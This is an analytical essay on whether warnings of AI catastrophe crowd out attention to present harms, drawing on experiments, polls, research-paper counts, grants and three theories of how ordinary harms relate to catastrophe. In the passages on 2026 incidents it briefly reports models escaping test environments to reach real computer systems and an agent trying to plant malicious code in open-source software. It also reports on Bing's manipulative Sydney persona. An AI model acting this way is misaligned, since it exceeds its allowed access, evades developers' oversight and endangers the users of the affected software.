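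This conflicts with Price's advice to listen to the experts. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, and Price concedes that AI researchers are much less closely connected to the disaster being predicted. People who train models know most about how the models behave. But whether a misbehaving model could cause extinction also depends on power grids, laboratories, armies and governments, and an AI researcher may know no more about these than other people do. Hubinger's opinion that his company lacks a plan for alignment therefore deserves more weight than his figure of 10%.

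Some of what Richards and his coauthors called hypothetical in 2023 had happened by 2026. That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. No employer or police force had bought the models to do this, so the incidents fit poorly with the view that AI's harms come from how institutions use it. They are evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and that companies cannot always contain those systems. But the incidents fall far short of extinction, and the claim that AI could kill everyone still depends on a forecast of future abilities.

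Some opponents came closer together on the question of who should decide. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, says it will cause many kinds of catastrophic harm either way, and asks why private companies should have such power over the future. Coxon, who does fear extinction, had given much the same reason for resigning.

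## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms

The distraction argument predicts crowding out, in which more concern or work on catastrophic risk causes less on present harms. This could happen at three levels:

- Individual concern: someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may care less about unfair hiring.
- Research effort: a doctoral student who studies deceptive models is not studying discrimination.
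- Money and political attention: a foundation may cut its grants to civil rights groups, or a legislature may put off a bill on discrimination.

People can worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about present harms, but a foundation can't spend the same money or time on both. So the public could keep caring about present harms even while budgets moved away from them. Unfortunately, the evidence on crowding out is strongest for individuals and weakest for budgets.

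### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). They preregistered all three studies, filing their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

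In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Each headline came with a short introduction. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on one or more of these measures:

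- Capability: how likely AI is to cause a given problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it occurred.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. Study 3 used all three questions.

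The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the scale. The adjusted P-values account for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi preregistered. Testing 69 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average. A P-value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
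| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
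| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The numbers for immediate risks would be negative if concern about catastrophe crowded out concern about present harms. Six of the seven are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly different from zero after adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm.

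The exception is perceived impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. Its adjusted P-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional cutoff of 0.05, but on its own this result would still be a good reason to take the distraction argument seriously. It is also what one would expect if having just thought about extinction makes bias look smaller.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, and the P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a fall of 0.1 points. The studies also differed in design. Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated all the statements rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind, as in Study 2.

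The answers to the impact question are hard to interpret. People in Study 3 thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Either they weren't imagining everyone dying, or they were using the scale to rate something other than the size of the harm.

The experiments also tested a single reading of five headlines rather than years of following the news, so they can't show whether repeated warnings gradually reduce concern about present harms, or how long any effect lasts. Many participants, including people in the control group, had presumably heard warnings of extinction before 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing a little more.

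Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against a strong version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about other harms. They provide much less evidence about the version that concerns institutions. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but an editor who runs a story about extinction has less room for one about wrongful arrests. The experiments gave people extra stories without taking any away. The distraction argument also depends most on the attention of legislators, funders and journalists, and an online sample of the public may be a poor guide to how they behave.

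### Messages in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. On October 20 and 21, 2025, each person saw 15 screens of four messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. The 18 messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

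The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilize the public to demand rules on AI. They were looking for a message that works, not trying to find out which risk is greatest. They believe that AI could cause extinction, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like them to act, so the result went against the message that had persuaded them.

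The low score for extinction shows that people found other messages more compelling. It doesn't show whether hearing about extinction makes them care less about jobs, because in a forced choice one theme can gain only if another loses.

Some messages about present harms also scored poorly, including those about inequality and mental health, though a single unpopular message lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues mention bias alongside extinction as a danger that may seem far removed from daily life, so someone campaigning against discriminatory hiring software may face much the same difficulty as someone warning about extinction. Even the popular themes do not necessarily lead to action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem with politics.

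Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These figures make it harder to believe that extinction dominated public attention, though people can worry about something without looking it up.

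### Polls in 2026

By late September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, Americans had heard many warnings about AI catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. That figure might have fallen if the warnings had crowded out everyday concerns.

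Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This choice is close to the dispute between the two framings but doesn't quite match it, because people using AI to harm humanity could mean a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon made using AI, or, arguably, a present harm, such as a government using AI to watch its citizens.

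Some pollsters have repeated the same question over several years, which gives a rough picture of the trend:

- In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.
- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.
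- Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%.

Fear of job losses has therefore grown, and so has fear of extinction, at least among liberals. If nothing else had changed, crowding out would have made fear of job losses fall as fear of extinction rose. But AI improved enormously over these years, which could have raised both fears even if each took some attention from the other. The figures also come from separate surveys, so they can't show whether the people who became more worried about extinction became less worried about something else.

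Fear that AI will cause human extinction is unlikely to have displaced many of voters' other priorities, at least before September, because few voters who had that fear made AI a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so most of those who named AI seem to have had other reasons.

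Which harm ranks highest in a poll depends partly on the options the pollster offers. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation. But RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll in which the biggest worry was higher electricity costs, at 29%. Blackouts came next, at 24%, and job losses were at 21%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that wording hardly affects the overall mood, since each of five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. Wording does affect the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey.

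None of these questions is about discrimination by AI systems or wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, two of the harms that critics of extinction talk name most often. To find out whether concern about these harms has fallen, a pollster would have to ask the same question, preferably of the same people, before and after a wave of warnings about catastrophe.

### Research papers since 2020

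Counting papers is easier than measuring concern. Silva and Serena Oduro, whose study found that hardly any safety papers mention race, also measured how fast safety and ethics research grew at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

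Silva and Oduro argue that safety is overshadowing ethics. Safety papers did overtake ethics papers in 2025, after growing fastest between 2023 and 2024. But ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of conference papers throughout, and the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled because the conferences were expanding so quickly. The share that safety gained came from the rest of machine learning.

At the seven machine learning and language conferences, where most ethics papers and nearly all safety papers appear, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. This figure fits crowding out better, but the counts don't show that safety research caused the fall, and they can't show what would have happened without the boom in safety. Some safety researchers might have worked on discrimination instead, but others might have worked on making models more capable.

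The growth of safety research would matter less to critics if the research also dealt with present harms. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11%) mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The 11% share barely changed as safety research grew.

Most safety papers don't deal directly with catastrophe either. Just 28 concern the topics closest to it:

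- 14 study scheming and deception by AI systems.
- 11 test models for dangerous capabilities.
- 2 study control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.
- 1 studies biological risk.

About 72% of safety papers concern interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. If safety research has drawn people away from work on present harms, most of them have gone into technical work on how models behave, which may have nothing to do with extinction.

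### How definitions shape the counts

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that these numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. They defined it as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put work on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. Work on social bias in language models counted as ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one in companies' safety policies. The language models they used to classify papers saw only titles and abstracts.

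Roytburg and Miller had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety, which included robustness and explainability. Of the 1,882 papers in both datasets that they had labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro's models classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, at 81%. "Ethics" therefore has fairly stable boundaries in this literature but "safety" does not, so any claim about how large safety has become depends on how it is defined.

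The 11% figure also depends on a coding rule that neither generic references to "harmful content" nor catastrophic risk on its own counted as harm to people. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb might therefore count as mentioning no harm to people, even though its purpose is to prevent it. A second language model's labels on this question matched the first's for about 85% of papers, so the labels are reasonably consistent, but this doesn't show that the rule is broad enough.

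The figure of 28 is probably an undercount of research on catastrophe. The study counted each paper under one main topic, so a red-teaming paper that tested whether a model would help with weapons could count only as red-teaming. The study also left out workshops, preprints and industry reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, so they added material from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their own collection.

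The topics within ethics research can also change while its overall share stays steady. Privacy accounts for 949 of the 4,226 ethics papers, and for almost half of those at two of the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Only 27 papers in six years had surveillance and policing as their main topic. Developing a mathematical method for training models on private data and documenting wrongful arrests both count as ethics research, but they would do quite different things for someone arrested by mistake. The number of papers on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but their share of ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%.

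### Four ways the fields deal with each other

If the two fields were fighting over the same ground, one might expect their papers to argue with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored papers from 1 to 4 on two scales and treated a score of 3 or 4 as high. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. Integration is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. The combinations give four modes:

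| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Each mode has something to be said for it:

- Disengagement lets researchers get on with technical work without taking a side, but leaves stereotypes about the other field unchallenged.
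- Compartmentalized coexistence puts the concerns of both fields side by side and avoids the disagreements. For example, one team handles fairness and another handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. This can hold a broad coalition together, though each field may then reinvent what the other already knows.
- Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly and looking for problems to work on together.
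- Radical confrontation tries to discredit the other side. At its best it exposes whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, and at its worst it turns into personal attacks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor bridging on specific problems. They don't want to merge the communities, because separate groups may notice different things.

They describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but their scores only record whether a paper engages, not why. They found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, but many of these papers may have no reason to. Someone who compares two measures of fairness in lending does not need a view on loss of control. So the high rate of disengagement is weak evidence of hostility. It is also weak evidence about crowding out, since two fields can ignore each other while competing for the same grants.

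The papers that do engage often discuss which values an AI system should have. About 31% of bridging papers deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Some take a method from safety, such as training a model on people's preferences, and ask whose preferences it should use. The subject is also contentious, because some critics deny that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a model. No bridging paper deals with technical robustness, the subject of a fifth of disengaged papers, so shared technical problems alone don't seem to have brought the fields together.

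Co-authorship shows a similar separation. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of no more than five co-authors connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. They also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. Most of this fragility has little to do with safety and ethics in particular, since the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random, and co-authorship networks usually depend on a few very prolific people.

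None of these studies follows individual careers. A count of doctoral students who moved from ethics to safety, or who chose between offers from both, would be much more direct evidence about crowding out than how many papers they later wrote or who their co-authors were.

### Grants

Crowding out is most plausible in funding, but few figures are available, and most are from 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which fights bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, about three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend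 more than $200 million on work to reduce AI's present harms.

These organizations did not lose their funding as soon as warnings of extinction made the news. The warnings may even have helped them by drawing attention to AI. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the warnings. The grants might also have been even larger without the warnings. And a few well-known recipients may not represent the whole field, since smaller groups have less access to donors.

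No comparable yearly funding totals for the two fields seem to exist. Compiling them would mean applying one definition of safety and one of ethics to every grant, which is difficult for the same reasons that classifying papers is. An analyst would also have to work out where new money for safety came from, because safety totals would rise whether or not that money had been diverted from work on present harms. They would rise if a foundation closed its program on algorithmic discrimination to open one on loss of control. They would also rise if a donor who became rich from technology and had only ever cared about extinction funded safety research, which would take nothing away from civil rights groups.

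### Voters before the 2026 midterms

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 2,140 American adults about five weeks before the November 2026 congressional elections. About eight in ten said government should give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

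So voters did not treat a present harm and loss of control as competing concerns, and a candidate could have promised action on both without offending either party's supporters. But this survey, too, let people rate every goal as important, so it gives little help to a legislature that has a few weeks left in its session and must decide which bill to vote on first.

Voters also agreed on measures that could serve both aims. In AP-NORC's polling, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development; 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI than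 stop it. But "safety standards" could mean a test for bias or a test for help with biological weapons, and support for standards in general does not show which test voters would put first.

Local costs may have more political force than either discrimination or extinction. In the poll that RealClearPolling describes, only 12% supported a data center if it would raise monthly energy prices by $50. People see a higher electricity bill every month and don't need a theory of AI to understand it, which may be why it outranked job losses in the same poll. Concern about electricity bills could displace concern about both discrimination and extinction, which complicates the idea that those two concerns compete only with each other.

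In an AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents said neither party would handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. With so few voters committed to either party on AI, candidates had reason to try out different AI issues.

Voter polls can't show which of those issues candidates stressed, or whether warnings of extinction displaced the others. Finding out would require a count of advertisements, speeches and campaign spending by subject, with figures from earlier campaigns for comparison. Even then, a candidate who talked about electricity bills instead of biased hiring might have been following the polls.

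## Three theories of how ordinary harms and catastrophe are related

In the distraction argument, present harms and catastrophe are separate problems that compete for attention. If ordinary harms can grow into a catastrophe, or if the ordinary use of AI brings one about, some of the work on one problem is also work on the other. Researchers have proposed at least three theories of the connection. Their proponents disagree about whether a catastrophe would come from AI doing damage, would come from AI working well, or probably wouldn't happen at all, so they recommend different policies.

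### Harms that build up until a shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Most earlier writers had the decisive route in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, took a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

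The accumulative route has five steps:

1. Different AI systems do limited damage in different places. For example, deepfakes make news less trustworthy, and automation costs people their jobs.
2. The damage spreads through existing connections, as the failure of one power station can overload others.
3. Separate problems make each other worse. A government that meets resistance to surveillance may respond with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance.
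4. Institutions lose the capacity to correct mistakes, so each new disruption does more lasting damage.
5. A shock that a healthier society would survive causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario, which she calls a perfect storm, takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered one. Criminals have linked hijacked household devices into networks that can attack infrastructure, and personalized propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible.

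Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilized, collapse. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people distrustful and divided, so unrest spreads and attempts to restore order fail. Errors by AI systems in health care and communications, once minor, become serious. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

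The scenario would illustrate the theory better if its trigger were a small shock. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster in any society, so it is hard to tell how much the accumulated harms contributed.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread around the world, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, partly because countries could still trade with and learn from each other.

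Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly institutions repair them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI adds 5 points of damage to a society each year and institutions repair a fifth of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 25 points, because a fifth of 25 is 5. If the damage also weakens the institutions, so that they repair only a tenth of it each year, the total rises toward 50. A society that collapses at 40 points would collapse only in the second case, although AI adds the same amount of damage each year in both. To tell which case a society is in, an analyst would need to know the rate of repair and the point of collapse as well as the number of AI incidents.

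Nobody can yet use the theory to tell when a threshold is near. Kasirzadeh suggests that setting one would require historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but she leaves the task to later work and lists early warning signals among the open questions. Climate scientists can at least track the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but there is no single equivalent measure for AI's social harms. She responds to the objection that the theory is too complex to be useful by arguing that the world is this complex and that regulators can use the theory to decide what to monitor. That is a good reason to collect data, but regulators can't use the data as a warning until someone works out what level is dangerous.

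She recommends two layers of governance. Bodies that each monitor one sector would share data about how harms combine, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the development of the most advanced AI, because the decisive route is also possible. She also wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms compound and how a superintelligence might fail.

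On this theory, a regulator who fights disinformation or digital surveillance may also be reducing existential risk. But some AI ethics researchers might object to how the theory unites the two framings. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications. Unfair hiring software that did little to weaken institutions would get low priority in a plan to prevent collapse, however badly it treated applicants.

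### Losing influence while everything works

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which nothing has to break and no AI system has to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them simply by being necessary, and this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Replacing people would weaken both kinds:

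- In the economy, companies make what households want because households have money to spend. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition forces companies to adopt it. Workers' share shrinks, and companies may then earn more by supplying AI-run businesses than by supplying households.
- States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and relied on machines for security would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to be less responsive to the public.
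- In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to lose its means of spreading. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas too. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Posts and news stories about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

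Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to keep another in check shifts the burden. If the state makes up for lost wages by supporting everyone from taxes on AI, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, which could end in extinction, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy is growing quickly.

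*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both this process and Kasirzadeh's as a gradual loss of control that involves many agents and that nobody intends. This grouping obscures the fact that Kasirzadeh's collapse requires a series of things to go wrong, whereas people could lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if every product works as intended.

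That makes the catastrophe a side effect of deployment in the strict sense. Companies want lower costs and governments want better services, but nobody has to want people to lose influence. The catastrophe is also an externality, because an employer who replaces a recruiter with software saves the recruiter's salary, while society as a whole bears the slight loss of human influence. The software might pass both a test for dangerous capabilities and an audit for bias. Software that treated every applicant fairly would probably spread faster and replace recruiters sooner. So this theory connects catastrophe with the use of AI, but not with most of the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

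The theory is hard to test early, even with figures for wages and employment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages today would not rule out a later collapse.

Their proposals fall into four groups:

- Measure the loss of influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.
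- Limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate.
- Strengthen people's influence with faster and more representative democratic procedures, and perhaps with AI delegates that argue for each person's interests.
- Study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests, a problem that they think aligning each system separately would not solve.

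"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule when it forbids a more valuable use of AI, and a country that limits its use of AI may fall behind one that does not. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence to AI.

The main objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models feedback that makes harms worse but leaves out feedback that limits them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have since gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.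 Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security, for instance, may help it absorb job losses, so he thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence is unlikely.

The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance. They think people who refuse to automate will lose out to people who automate, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest.

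Resistance probably helps most before AI can replace the people resisting, because a strike works by withholding labor the employer needs. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. But people who act early could get protections written into law while politicians still depend on their votes and taxes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Jedlička also thinks that conflict over AI, driven by what people expect it to do, could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

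### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call it normal because they expect it to spread as earlier technologies did, over decades and with people in control. They reason as follows:

1. Researchers improve AI methods, perhaps quickly.
2. Turning the methods into products takes longer, and reorganizing workplaces around the products takes longer still. Organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.
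3. Regulators and managers therefore have time to respond. Companies have their own reason to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.
4. People and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies discrimination, inequality, job losses and other existing problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these systemic problems matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. They describe this as roughly a shift from Kasirzadeh's decisive risk to her accumulative risk. But they think her account relies too heavily on attackers, when the ordinary pursuit of profit is worrying enough, and they doubt that the resulting harms would be existential.

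Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. A capable system would first have to gain power and then use it against people. Researchers who fear a superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make the system's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what a system can reach. For example, a company can give the system only the data and tools its task requires, and install a circuit breaker that automatically stops it if it exceeds a limit.

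"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment (a disaster caused by an AI system with the wrong goals) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements settled whether the asteroid would hit, but anyone who had to decide what to do before then would have had to act on the 2%. The fact that a risk is speculative is therefore a good reason to research it, but a weaker reason to give it low priority, unless the research will be finished before decisions have to be made.

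They favor resilience, which means improving society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, support for a free press and fair labor markets, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting who may have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download.

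Narayanan and Kapoor have two main complaints about nonproliferation besides the difficulty of enforcing it. It concentrates power in a few companies, and it fails all at once if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. In their 2026 essay, they point to automated tools for finding security holes in software, which have been far better than unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defense because defenders could use them too.

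In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all of these. Giving an order to a handful of AI companies is much simpler. This is a serious difficulty for their position, since governments are unlikely to carry out the policy they recommend. Resilience can still appeal to people who consider the risks larger than Narayanan and Kapoor do. RAND, a policy research organization, argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and systemic.

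### Slow adoption and human control in 2026

The assumption of slow adoption has held up fairly well for the economy as a whole. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepts it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

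Software development is a harder case. In a note on the pace of automation, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, and that this change took about a year. Those companies still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. So the profession has survived, but the way engineers work changed in much less time than decades.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects much faster change (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). He told economists and policymakers in October that AI had begun to operate at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Discovery can be fast while economic change stays slow for a while, because new drugs still need trials and new power plants still need to be built. This is less likely if AI also speeds up trials and construction.

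Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay that attackers do not have to wait for organizations to change. The same seems true of an AI system that escapes its developers' control, since nobody has to adopt it first.

The incidents of summer 2026 challenge the assumption about control more directly. In one of them, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The models that broke out of test environments that summer reached real computer systems while they were still being developed and tested. Narayanan and Kapoor had imagined a robot that takes an order to fetch paperclips quickly too literally and tries to steal them. In their example, the robot's owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting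 it with anything important. But trusting AI with important work only gradually does not prevent harm that models cause during development and testing.

However, the incidents did little damage, and the companies discovered them. That fits the view that ordinary security measures can contain misbehaving systems, although the models' limited abilities may have mattered more.

The 2025 essay treated gradually increasing automation of AI research as more likely than a sudden moment of recursive self-improvement. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gives more prominence to an important condition, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

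Narayanan explains why in a note on automation, which responds to a chart Anthropic published about its own work. The chart still showed 0% at the highest level of automation. He argues that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, and even further from an explosion of progress. People do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. Their involvement slows everything down, but it also gives them chances to notice problems and intervene.

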